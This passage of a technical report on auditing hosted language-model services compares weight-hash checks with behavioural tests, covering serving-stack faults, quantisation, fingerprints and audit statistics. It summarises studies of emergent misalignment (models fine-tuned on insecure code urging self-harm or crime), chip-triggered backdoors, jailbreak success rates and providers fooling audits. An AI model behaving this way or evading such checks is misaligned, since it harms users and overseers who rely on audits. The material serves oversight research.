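| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2% | 74.3% | 10.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 90.8% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 91.7% | 91.8% | 0.1 |

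Two of Ollama's defaults explain most of the large gaps. Ollama added an extra start-of-text token even when the team told it not to change the prompt. Removing the token raised Llama's score by 8.3 points and the DeepSeek model's by 7.4. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which probably hurts a model that must reuse the same numbers through a long calculation. Switching the penalty off raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.7 points and Llama's by 1.7. The DeepSeek model's two gains total more than its 16.6-point gap, so their effects probably overlap.

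Smaller differences came from how each program stores and reuses earlier results, rounds numbers, and breaks exact ties between tokens. On GPQA, the set of 198 science questions, changing one of these features moved the DeepSeek model's score by up to 3.5 points, or seven questions. None of the features consistently raised or lowered scores.

Comparing individual answers reveals more differences than comparing total scores. The DeepSeek model's final answers under Ollama differed from the reference's on 27% of the GSM8K problems, while the scores differed by only 16.6 points.

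The choice of program also affected safety. Pape and colleagues used JailbreakBench, a set of prompts written to get past a model's refusals. The success rate against the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 percentage points between programs, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted nearly all the prompts on every program. A safety result for the DeepSeek model on one program therefore may not hold on another, even if the weight hashes match.

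Published scores often make poor reference records for the same reason. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 conference papers whose authors had run open models themselves. Of the 2,257 papers that came without code, only 36% named the inference software.

### One open model on many hosts

Comparisons of commercial hosts are less controlled, because an outsider can't confirm that every host loaded the same weights, but they show how much behaviour differs between hosts in practice.

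Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, runs the official weights of several open models on its own machines and reports each host's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy it gets there. The index averages three tests, which cover tool calls, very hard questions and reasoning over long documents. *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 15 hosts of that OpenAI model, with scores from 78% at Google Vertex to 104% at Amazon Bedrock. Ten of the 15 reached at least 97%. The model's native format is already 4-bit, so hosts have little reason to round its weights further, and the firm attributes low scores to the serving stack. Some hosts scored 22% on the tool-call test, compared with 37% for the reference, because they formatted or read the calls differently. Some produced far fewer reasoning tokens at the same effort setting.

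For GLM-5.2, the hosts with the tightest limits on output length scored half the reference score or less on the hard questions, because the limit cut off the model's reasoning. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, matched the reference.

Epoch AI, a research group, ran similar tests and found that the choice of host caused the most variation in open models' scores. Some hosts cut answers off below their advertised limit. When the group reached Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, the reasoning setting for gpt-oss-120b did not arrive correctly, and the model performed the same at all three effort levels. Epoch AI also counted failed requests as wrong answers, so some of the variation came from hosts rejecting requests because of rate limits rather than from the models' answers.

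A single host can also give different answers to the same request. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) used OpenRouter to ask eight open models to classify sentences from British party manifestos, 100 times per sentence at temperature zero. Depending on the model, between 26% and 92% of sentences got the same label every time. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within hosts rather than between them. The labels never varied when the team used its own hardware.

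Moonshot's tool-call benchmark helps to locate a fault because it reports two scores. The first measures whether a host's copy of Kimi K2 calls tools on the same requests as Moonshot's official service:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the host's tool calls made where the official service also made one, and R is the share of the official service's calls that the host's copy reproduces. The second score is the share of the host's calls with a valid format. The table combines results from Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, dated November 2025, with the F1 score that vLLM published after the template repair.

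| | F1 | Valid format |
|---|---|---|
| Official service, repeated runs | 84% on average | 100% |
| vLLM | 84% | 76% |
| Groq | 70% | 100% |
| Nebius | 51% | 84% |

The repaired vLLM copy agreed with the official service about as well as the official service agreed with itself. It still made some calls in the wrong format, which Moonshot's service prevents with extra software. Groq's calls were all valid, so it would have scored perfectly on a test of format alone, but it made them on the wrong requests. That points to a difference in the prompt, the settings or the model's computation.

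### Symptoms and tests for each layer

| Layer | Typical symptom | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | The model continues the user's text or rarely calls tools | Build the complete prompt by hand and send it as raw text |
| System prompt | All replies shift together in length, tone or caution | Compare the product with the bare API, then remove the prompt's lines one at a time |
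| Sampling settings | Repetitive or erratic wording | Set every parameter explicitly, including penalties, and check that changing the temperature changes the replies |
| Reasoning effort and output limit | Shorter reasoning, cut-off answers, failures on hard questions | Count output tokens at each effort level and request a very long answer |
| Conversation history | Good answers at first, then forgetfulness and repetition | Compare an old session, resumed after a break, with a new one given the same full history |
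| Inference software | Different answers to many questions, sometimes with similar total scores | Run identical tokens through a second program on the same machine |
| Hardware and compiler | Absurd characters or missing obvious words, now and then | Repeat the same prompts many times on each type of chip |
| Routing | Faults in some conversations and none in others | Open many new conversations and log whatever each reply reveals about its server |
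| Tool handling | Sensible decisions to use a tool, followed by failed calls | Read the model's raw output before the software interprets it |

In the first test, the vLLM engineer assembled Kimi K2's prompt outside vLLM and sent it to an endpoint that accepts plain text. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault had to be in how vLLM applied the template. The engineer also found a subtler error, in which vLLM turned an empty message into a list and the template printed the list's code into the prompt. Comparing the exact tokens that reach the model is the surest way to find errors like that, but customers of a hosted service usually can't see those tokens.

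Some ready-made benchmarks suit particular layers. Kimi's set for checking hosts first tests whether the service enforces the required sampling settings, because misuse of those settings had caused many of the odd scores that users reported. It then uses long mathematics problems to detect quantisation and errors in stored intermediate results, which short tests tend to miss. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* dates every result, since a host can change its settings the next day.

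The same symptom can come from different layers. Short answers can come from a system prompt, a low effort setting, an output limit or Ollama's defaults. Ollama's defaults made the DeepSeek model's GPQA answers more than 9,000 tokens shorter on average. An auditor can use a symptom to choose which test to run, but still has to change one layer and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Limits of the comparison with gene expression

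A badly served model looks like an unexpressed gene from outside, because the stored information is intact but the expected trait is missing, though the cause lies in a different place in each case.

A microbe's genome partly controls its own expression, as with the flagellar switch in *Salmonella*, so biologists can predict more of the microbe's traits from its sequence as they learn what particular mutations do. A model's serving stack is separate from its weight file, so nobody could have learned from Claude's weights that Anthropic would add a line about brevity on 16 April and remove it four days later.

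A behavioural result also goes out of date faster than a serotype does. The flagellar switch flips only rarely, and a mutation passes to all of a cell's descendants, whereas an operator can edit a system prompt in minutes, for every user at once, without changing the weights.

Because an open model's weights are separate from its serving stack, an auditor can also move them to a clean stack and repeat the test. If the expected behaviour returns, the original stack was at fault. Moving a bacterial isolate with a jammed genetic switch to another laboratory doesn't help in the same way, because the switch moves with it and the isolate still fails the antibody test.

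Bacterial growth conditions are a closer match for the serving stack, because the laboratory chooses the growth medium much as a model's host chooses its settings. The files that accompany a model are partly like genes and partly like growth conditions. Kimi K2's template comes with the weights, as a genetic switch comes with its gene, but Moonshot could repair the template without changing the weights.

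The weights still influence how much a change in the stack matters. Ollama's defaults lowered the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by 16.6 points but left Qwen3 4B's almost unchanged, partly because Qwen's template doesn't use a start-of-text token. In the extreme case, somebody plants the dependence on purpose. Pape and colleagues cite security research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours activated by a trigger, in this case the slightly different arithmetic of a particular chip or program. The backdoor is always in the model's weights but activates only on some machines. A safety test on a machine that doesn't activate it would miss it, and a later hash check would confirm only that the service runs the same backdoored file.

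## Changed weights that one check misses

A service can also run weights that differ from the reference and still pass one of the checks. For example, a lineage fingerprint is designed to match a fine-tuned model to its base, whatever the fine-tuning taught it. The *Salmonella* Infantis variants in Italy similarly had core genomes that matched ordinary Infantis, although they no longer showed its O antigen.

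### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour on subjects that the training never touched. Jan Betley and colleagues reported an example in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to code, some of its answers told users to electrocute themselves or argued for the eradication of humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026).

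Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that a second language model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which kept gibberish out of the count. On eight questions that the team had selected, 20% of answers were misaligned, compared with 6% on 48 questions that it had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training requests presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

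In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment by training GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. The model became broadly misaligned each time, but not when trained on correct answers. When asked for quick ways to make money, a version trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. A lineage fingerprint should match the original, misaligned and repaired versions to the same base.

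Domingues and colleagues published the latest follow-up in November 2026. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour, they compared the rate before training, r, with the rate afterwards, r′:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

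A model that deceived in 50% of answers before training and 75% afterwards would score 0.5, because the rate rose by half the remaining distance to 100%. The table gives each model's average score across behaviours and datasets, and the average change in its scores on three ordinary benchmarks.

| Model | Average Δ | Change in benchmark score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
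| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

The benchmark scores of six of the eight models changed by at most 1.7 points. An auditor would need more than 11,000 questions per version to detect a fall from 70% to 68.3%, under the same assumptions as in the Claude Code example. Qwen3-8B improved slightly on the benchmarks while its behaviour got worse.

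A short behavioural test can also miss changed weights. After training on insecure code, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, although discrimination had risen by 0.18 on the scale above. A general comparison of outputs might well detect the change, because the training also made many replies less coherent. The share of coherent replies from Qwen3-8B fell by 26.5 percentage points.

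The result for Qwen3.8-27B may be due more to the training method than to the model. The team's method changed the attention weights in only 16 of the model's 64 layers, because the other 48 use a different design. The team also did only one training run for each combination of model and dataset.

Researchers disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it in Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice. Training on 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and later bad training had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the team matched their lengths, bad training could misalign the model again. Nadaf's runs on the same model did not reproduce the security-course result. Versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5%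 to 8.0% for versions trained on the security-course data.

These results weaken some explanations of the effect, but narrow training still changed answers to unrelated questions in both studies. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 17% to 35% across four models and three datasets.

### How small the weight change can be

Many of these experiments used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition called an adapter. The simplest version, a rank-1 adapter, replaces a weight matrix W with

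W′ = W + s b aᵀ

where a and b are lists of numbers and s is a fixed scale. If W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, it holds 26.2 million weights, while a and b together hold 10,240 numbers, or 0.04% as many. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) describes rank-1 adapters on the attention and feed-forward matrices in every layer of Qwen2.5-32B. Together they have less than 0.03% as many trainable numbers as the model. Adding b aᵀ can still shift every weight in the matrix slightly, so the percentage measures how few numbers specify the change, not how few weights move.

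In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained the same Qwen model on Betley's insecure code with adapters of different ranks. A higher rank allows a more complicated change to the weights.

| What they trained | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapters | 10.4% |
| Rank-8 adapters | 7.4% |
| Rank-32 adapters | 5.1% |
| Rank-64 adapters | 1.3% |
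| All the weights | About 0.3% |

The smallest adapters led to the most misaligned answers. Training all the weights shifted the model's activations about 1.75 times as far as the rank-1 adapters did but produced hardly any misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter can't store a separate skill for writing insecure code, so training instead strengthens a general tendency to misbehave that the model already has.

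This pattern doesn't always hold. Two smaller Qwen models showed no peak at rank 1, and training all the weights of the 32-billion-weight model on bad medical advice made about 22% of its answers misaligned. An auditor therefore can't use how far a model's weights or activations have moved to judge how much its conduct has changed.

A hash check can also miss an adapter. A host can keep the adapter in a separate file and leave the original weight file unchanged, so the hash of the original file still matches. To detect the adapter, the auditor needs the hash of every file that the service loads.

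A model's behaviour can depend on a tiny fraction of its weights. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights to zero; in a model with 14 billion weights, 0.001% is 140,000. This sharply reduced the model's compliance with harmful requests and did only limited damage to its general abilities. The team also removed a different small set of weights before fine-tuning, which reduced emergent misalignment, although the models still learned the narrow bad advice. A fingerprint that summarises whole matrices would probably miss changes this small.

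A behavioural test for descent can miss the same changes. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, search for prompts that make a base model slightly prefer one random word over another as the first word of its reply. If a suspect model shares enough of these preferences, they conclude that it descends from the base. They tested the method on 463 variants with further training and 230 quantised variants of five base models. It recognised most descendants and rarely accepted an unrelated model. The descendants it missed tended to have lost a lot of general ability, so it would probably still recognise a misaligned fine-tune with normal benchmark scores as a descendant.

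### The refusal-direction fingerprint

A lineage fingerprint can also use a part of the model that matters for safety. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) bases its fingerprint on how a model responds internally to harmful requests. Despite the title, the method is a weight check, because the auditor has to read the model's activations while running it.

They feed the model about 5,000 harmful prompts and 5,000 harmless ones. At each layer, they average the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, which gives μ_h for the harmful set and μ_s for the harmless set. The refusal direction at that layer is

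r = (μ_h − μ_s) / ‖μ_h − μ_s‖

If the averages were (4, 3) and (1, −1), the difference would be (3, 4), which has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). The fingerprint is the average of these directions over the middle 90% of layers, and the similarity of two models is the cosine between their fingerprints.

The published February 2026 results cover seven base models. Each range below runs from the lowest to the highest value among those models, except in the last two rows.

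| Change to the model | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Quantisation | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Adapters | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Other fine-tuning | 0.68 to 0.93 |
| Merging | 0.67 to 0.79 |
| Safety training undone (two models) | 0.47 and 0.50 |
| None: independently trained models | −0.02 to 0.03 |

Xu and Sheng also took 76 derivative models and assigned each to the most similar of six base families. All 76 assignments were correct.

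The lower scores in the fifth row come from two models altered to stop refusing harmful requests. Their similarity to the original was about 0.5, far higher than that of any unrelated model but lower than that of the ordinary derivatives. An auditor could use a threshold of 0.2 to test for descent and treat a score below 0.6 as a safety warning. Trace can't provide this warning because it scores every descendant close to 1.

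The drawback is that a low score has several possible causes. A pruned version of Llama 3.1 8B, with many weights removed to save computation, scored only 0.30 against a quantised version of the same model, lower than either of the models whose safety training had been undone. Merged models scored 0.67, close to the warning threshold, without any attack on their safety training. The fingerprint is also weaker evidence of descent than one that ignores refusals, because somebody might train a copy specifically to change its refusal direction. Xu and Sheng did not test the fingerprint against such training.

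The evidence for the warning is also thin. It comes from two models, both derived from Llama 3, but the paper lists only Llama 3.1 among its Llama base models, so part of the drop may reflect the difference between the two versions.

The fingerprint might not react to emergent misalignment at all. Rao and colleagues found that their misaligned models gave harmful answers to harmless questions but responded to harmful requests largely as before. In Domingues and colleagues' tests, refusal rates moved by at most 6.3 percentage points on average for any model, even where other behaviour changed a great deal. A high score would suggest that a model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, which is only one part of safe behaviour.

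### Quantised copies

A quantised file fails a hash check, but behavioural checks often accept it. Cai and colleagues tried Model Equality Testing on 8-bit quantised copies. For the smaller models, its detection rate stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the rate at which it would flag an unchanged model.

*API-TAIL* gives results for commercial endpoints that openly use 4-bit weights. The check flagged the three that served Qwen3.8-27B in at most 0.3% of audits, whether the replies were short or long. The five that served Gemma-4-31B-it also passed nearly every audit with short replies, but their results with long replies varied widely.

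| Irregularity besides the 4-bit weights | Flagged, short replies | Flagged, long replies |
|---|---|---|
| None found | 0.9% | 13.5% |
| Ignored the temperature setting | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Ignored the temperature setting | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Ignored the temperature setting | 0.9% | 36.0% |
| Ignored the temperature setting and added a system prompt | 0.4% | 52.5% |

Only the first row comes close to isolating quantisation. Its rate of 13.5% is about twice the highest rate for an ordinary Gemma endpoint (6.9%). But another Gemma endpoint, which ignored the temperature setting and did not state its precision, had almost the same rate (13.4%). The higher rates in the table could therefore come from the sampling settings or the system prompt as much as from quantisation.

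Small differences add up more over long replies. If each token is slightly more surprising than expected, the total excess grows in proportion to the reply's length, while the random variation grows only with its square root. Going from 30 to 400 tokens would therefore multiply the standardised score by about 3.7. But the check fits a temperature to the whole batch, which cancels much of any shift that affects all replies equally, so reply length can explain only part of the pattern.

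The check's permitted settings deliberately include 8-bit and 4-bit weights, so a pass here isn't an error. A customer whose contract promises 16-bit precision needs a different test, such as recomputing the tokens with Token-DiFR.

Average accuracy doesn't reliably show whether a quantised copy gives the same answers as the original. Cai and colleagues found that most scores stayed close to the originals, but some fell or rose by more. An 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on a set of mathematics problems, while an 8-bit copy of Llama 3 70B rose from 29.6% to 33.2% on GPQA. Similarly, Solberg's integer conversions changed many of one Qwen model's most likely next tokens, but two others lost little accuracy.

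A changed model can keep almost the same accuracy if its gains and losses cancel out. Suppose the original model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. Its quantised copy gets 40 of those wrong but correctly answers 38 that the original missed. Accuracy falls only from 70.0% to 69.8%, although 78 answers have switched between right and wrong. McNemar's statistic, which the Pavia study used to compare sequencing with antibodies, would be (40 − 38)² / 78, or 0.05, far below the 3.84 needed to show a difference in accuracy.

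The hospital from the first example might care a lot about the 40 new errors. It would have to compare the two models question by question to find them. It should also run the original model twice, because some answers would change by chance even if the weights stayed the same.

### Distilled imitations

A model distilled to imitate another can copy its tone, formatting and usual opinions without sharing its weights, so it might pass a comparison of everyday replies but should fail a lineage fingerprint check. Similarly, *Salmonella* Newport is a single serotype made up of distantly related lineages.

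Two checks can correctly link a distilled model to different sources. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B should match Llama in a lineage fingerprint but might match R1 in a test of style.

Xu and Sheng tested this model and found that its refusal direction had a similarity of 0.57 to that of a quantised Llama 3.1 8B. They attribute the low score to distillation, which they describe as passing on knowledge without keeping the original weights. But this model did inherit Llama's weights, which may be why its score was so far above zero. They did not compare it with R1, so we can't tell from this result whether it had acquired R1's refusal direction. A model trained by imitation, with no inherited weights, would test their explanation better.

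Probes that use only outputs give less consistent results. *TokenPrint*, for example, usually ranked another model above a distilled model's true base. The result probably also depends on what the imitation was trained on. A model trained on ordinary conversations learns how its teacher phrases things, but it is less likely to copy the teacher's mistakes about obscure facts, or the number the teacher usually picks between 1 and 100, unless those came up in the training data. Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge should therefore expose an imitation more reliably than a comparison of style.

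The name a model gives for itself is also weak evidence here. A model trained to imitate another may learn to repeat the other model's name, but Li and colleagues found that models also give wrong names without any copying.

### Behaviour that appears once in 10,000 answers

Fine-tuning can also add a behaviour that seldom appears. Suppose a changed model gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000 ordinary requests, at random. An auditor who sends n requests has a chance of

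1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

of seeing at least one dangerous answer. For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999), which is 29,956, or about 30,000.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Requests for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

For a rare behaviour, dividing three by its rate gives roughly the number of requests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An audit of 200 requests, the usual size in *API-TAIL*, would have only a 2% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 requests. If all 200 answers were harmless, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 1.5%.

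Sending 30,000 requests need not cost much. *API-TAIL* records charges of 0.7 to 15.5 cents per 200-request audit, so 30,000 requests would cost between about $1 and $23. Finding the dangerous answers is harder, because the auditor should expect only about three. An automatic grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 will also produce about 30 false flags, and somebody will have to read them all. If the grader misses a fifth of the dangerous answers, the auditor needs about 37,400 requests instead of 30,000.

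Even a confirmed dangerous answer doesn't prove that the weights have changed, because the reference model might give such answers just as often. Suppose the true rates are one in 10,000 for the reference and two in 10,000 for the service. An auditor would need about 235,000 requests to each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at a 5% false-alarm rate. Some behaviour also appears only on unusual inputs that random requests would almost never include. For example, Domingues and colleagues mention models that pass standard tests but misbehave in particular contexts.

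A hash check detects changed weights equally well however rarely the changed behaviour appears. If a service loads exactly the files that the safety evaluators tested, nobody has fine-tuned the model since.

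## Resolving a disagreement

When a weight check and a behavioural check disagree, one may be wrong, or both may be right about different things. The auditor can find out which by starting with the easiest tests and moving on to those that need the provider's help.

### From a disagreement to its cause

The auditor first repeats both checks. They download the weights file again and recompute its hash, because an incomplete download also changes the hash. They rerun the behavioural test on another day with new prompts.

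Repeating a check guards against errors due to chance, but not against errors with a lasting cause. With short replies, the check in *API-TAIL* wrongly flagged one honest Qwen endpoint in 3.5% of audits, the highest rate for any ordinary endpoint in that test. Two independent audits would both flag it only about once in 800 tries. But the same check flagged an endpoint with its own system prompt in 79% of audits, so two audits would both flag it about 62% of the time.

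The auditor should decide in advance how many times to repeat a check, and count every result. If a check has a 33% chance of detecting a substitute, an auditor who runs it up to three times and stops at the first pass will accept the substitute 96% of the time.

The next thing to confirm is that both checks test the same identity claim. Cai and colleagues define an honest provider as one that satisfies

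P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for every prompt x

where the two sides are the probabilities that the service and the specified model give output y. They call any departure from this a substitution, which would include an added system prompt. A test of this kind therefore examines the same-outputs claim, and a failure doesn't contradict a matching hash. Dates matter too. A hash from March and answers from May can both be correct if the provider updated the model in April.

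Some disagreements are only differences in how the results were reported. In the Pavia study, most of the differences between sequencing and antibody tests arose from whether a program gave a name or a formula. Similarly, two hosts may use different names for the same version of a model, or an evaluator may score rejected requests as wrong answers. Reading the raw replies and error messages will usually reveal such problems, but comparing final scores will not.

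If the disagreement remains, the auditor runs the checked weights on a trusted machine under the settings in the reference record. If this local copy reproduces the stored reference outputs, the file and the record are probably sound, and the difference comes from the service. If it reproduces the service's new answers instead, the record probably omits a setting, or the stored outputs came from a different file. If it matches neither, the local set-up may be at fault, as it was when vLLM left a marker out of Kimi K2's prompts. An outside auditor can't run a closed model, so the provider or an evaluator with access to the weights has to run this test.

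The auditor then starts from a working local copy and changes one serving layer at a time, restoring each before changing the next, until the difference appears. If no single change fully reproduces the difference, pairs are worth trying, because two settings can each cause part of it, as Ollama's defaults did.

Reproducing the difference shows only that a layer could be responsible, because different changes can have the same effect. For example, a new system prompt and a lower effort setting can both shorten answers. To learn which one the service uses, the auditor needs evidence from the service itself, such as an attestation, a recomputation of its tokens or the provider's configuration records. The provider can also reverse the suspected change so that the auditor can repeat the original test and see whether the difference disappears.

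Suppose the hospital's auditor follows this procedure and finds that the provider's model still gives different answers on a second day, while the local copy gives the old ones. Rounding the local copy's weights to 8 bits changes little, but adding a system prompt that asks for brief answers reproduces most of the new behaviour. The provider confirms that it added such a prompt, and when it removes the prompt for the hospital, the old answers return. The hash matched because the weights were unchanged, and the behavioural test failed because the prompt had changed the answers.

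### The four combinations of results

In this table, the weight check tests whether the file the provider supplied has the same hash as the approved file. The behavioural check compares the service's answers with the reference and allows for the permitted settings.

| Weight check | Behavioural check | Likely causes | Next test | Provisional verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The service runs the approved model, or a change is too small or rare for the behavioural check to detect | Find out the check's power against the changes that matter, and tie the file to the service | Accept, but only for the claims tested |
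| Pass | Fail | A changed serving stack, weights rounded on loading, a different file in use, or a false alarm | Run the file locally under the recorded settings | The file is right, but the service isn't approved |
| Fail | Pass | A re-saved file, a quantised copy, a fine-tune or a close imitation | Hash the numbers alone, then compute a lineage fingerprint | Don't rely on earlier safety tests unless the numbers match |
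| Fail | Fail | A different model, a new version, heavy modification, or an error in the reference record | Check the record, then compute a lineage fingerprint | Reject the identity claim until the provider explains |

Passing both checks is weaker evidence than it seems if the auditor hasn't confirmed that the service runs the inspected file. A provider could supply the approved file for inspection but run a 4-bit copy, which might still pass the behavioural check. In *API-TAIL*, endpoints with 4-bit weights passed nearly every audit that used short replies.

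An honest service will fail both checks if the auditor has recorded the wrong version of the model as the reference, so failing both doesn't necessarily indicate fraud.

### Whether to act on the weights or the behaviour

Sometimes the provider won't cooperate and the auditor has to act before finding the cause.

One argument for trusting the weights is that their hash is the same whoever computes it, and two hashes either match or don't. Weight checks have also done better at tracing which model another was derived from. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark study in which methods that read the weights directly were nearly perfect at this, while methods that used only outputs were less reliable.

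They attribute the gap to lost information. A language model repeatedly passes its intermediate results through non-linear functions, which can turn different values into nearly identical ones. To study the effect, they consider a single unit:

Y = f(WX + K)

The ZeroPrint paper considers a single unit whose output depends on its input through a weight, a constant and a non-linear function. It proves, using an approximation, that the rate at which the output changes with the input carries more than four times as much information about the weight as the output itself does. ZeroPrint estimates such rates from outside the model by replacing words in a prompt with others of similar meaning and measuring how the output changes. It did better than earlier output-based methods on the paper's own benchmark. A proof about one unit doesn't establish the same result for a whole language model, but it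 offers a plausible reason why outputs are worse evidence of descent.

The objection to relying on weight checks is that customers receive answers, which depend on more than the weights. Claude Code got worse in 2026 while the model's weights stayed the same. Some weight checks are also easy to misread, as the false accusation against Upstage showed.

A defender of weight checks can reply that the auditor should also hash everything else, including the prompt template, system prompt, settings and inference software. If all of these match, the service should behave as it did in the original tests, apart from differences due to chance and rounding. This works when the provider discloses or attests to every part, but it also requires a complete list of the parts that matter. Few auditors would have thought to list the compiler that caused one of Anthropic's faults in 2025.

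The argument for trusting behavioural tests is that harm comes from what a system does. An answer that recommends the wrong dose is dangerous whichever weights file produced it. A behavioural test also covers the whole service, including parts that nobody thought to record.

The main objection is that such a test checks only a small sample of answers, and a dishonest provider can pass it by sending the test questions to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues note that the provider could recognise these questions by comparing requests with the text of known benchmarks.

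Using private prompts, sending each only once, and continuing to test after approval all make behavioural tests harder to evade. These measures don't help much with rare behaviour, which still takes tens of thousands of requests to find. If the weights and serving stack match those in an earlier, larger safety test, the auditor can rely on that test's results instead of repeating it.

If the service's behaviour has changed in a way that could cause harm, the hospital should stop using it until somebody explains the change, even if the hash matches. If the weights have changed, the hospital should stop relying on its earlier safety tests, even if the everyday answers look the same.

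### How much a flag or a pass should change the auditor's estimate

A behavioural check is more informative in some situations than in others. Bayes' rule gives the probability of substitution after a flag:

P(S | flag) = P(S) × power / (P(S) × power + (1 − P(S)) × false-alarm rate)

P(S) is the auditor's estimate, before the test, of the probability that a provider sends some requests to a substitute model. Suppose P(S) is 10% and the substitute would receive a tenth of the requests. The provider might be committing fraud, but Cai and colleagues note that it might also reroute requests when the advertised model is overloaded.

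The hardest short-reply setting in *API-TAIL* involved Qwen3.8-27B and its previous release. With 200 requests, the check had a power of 0.33 and a highest false-alarm rate of 0.035. At those rates, if 200 of 2,000 providers were substituting models, the check would flag 66 of them and 63 of the 1,800 honest providers. A flag would therefore raise the probability that a provider is substituting from 10% to 51% (66 of 129). The check would pass the other 1,871 providers, including 134 that were substituting, so a pass would lower the probability only to 7%.

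The result depends on how much traffic the provider diverts. In the next table, the initial probability stays at 10% and the false-alarm rate at 0.035.

| Share of requests sent to the substitute | Power | Probability after a flag | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.09 | 22% | 9% |
| 10% | 0.33 | 51% | 7% |
| 25% | 0.73 | 70% | 3% |

The false-alarm rate matters as much. The 0.035 rate comes from the developer's own endpoint, while the 17 ordinary Qwen endpoints averaged about 0.004. With that average, a flag in the middle row would raise the probability to about 90%. An auditor testing an unfamiliar host could reasonably use the average, but should use the higher rate if the host is likely to apply a presence penalty, as the developer does.

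Sending more requests also helps. With 400 requests, the power in the middle row rises to 0.62. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 0.035, a flag would raise the probability to 66% and a pass would lower it to 4%.

A pass is uninformative if the test has no power to detect the suspected substitute. With long replies, the test had no power to detect the same previous release on the developer's platform, so the probability of that substitution is still 10% after a pass, even with 400 requests. With short replies, the power was 0.42, so a pass would lower the probability to about 6%. The auditor should therefore check whether the test can detect the suspected substitute before buying more requests.

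A matching file doesn't change these probabilities if the provider would have the right file whether or not it was substituting another model. For example, a company that sends a tenth of its requests to a substitute still needs the advertised model for the rest. An attestation for each reply would be much stronger evidence, because replies from the substitute couldn't carry a valid attestation for the approved weights.

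### Estimating errors without a perfect reference

These calculations need a test's power and false-alarm rate. Researchers can measure both on services whose models they know, but auditors often have no such services. Doctors face the same problem with diseases for which no test is reliable enough to settle every case.

Latent-class analysis is a statistical method for such cases. It treats each patient's true condition as unknown, or "latent", and looks for the error rates that best explain the pattern of test results. For two checks on AI services, A and B, the simplest version assumes that

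P(both flag) = s × p_A × p_B + (1 − s) × a_A × a_B

Here s is the share of services that run a substitute, p_A and p_B are the checks' powers, and a_A and a_B are their false-alarm rates. Similar equations give the chance that only A flags, only B flags or neither does.

One group of services isn't enough to solve for the five unknowns, because the four shares add up to 100% and so give only three independent numbers. A second group with a different share of substitutes gives three more numbers and adds only one unknown, making six of each. This is called the Hui–Walter method. It assumes that each test's error rates are the same in both groups, as *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* explains.

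An invented example shows what the analyst would see:

| Group of 1,000 services | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official hosts | 57 | 113 | 93 | 737 |
| Unofficial resellers | 245 | 205 | 105 | 445 |

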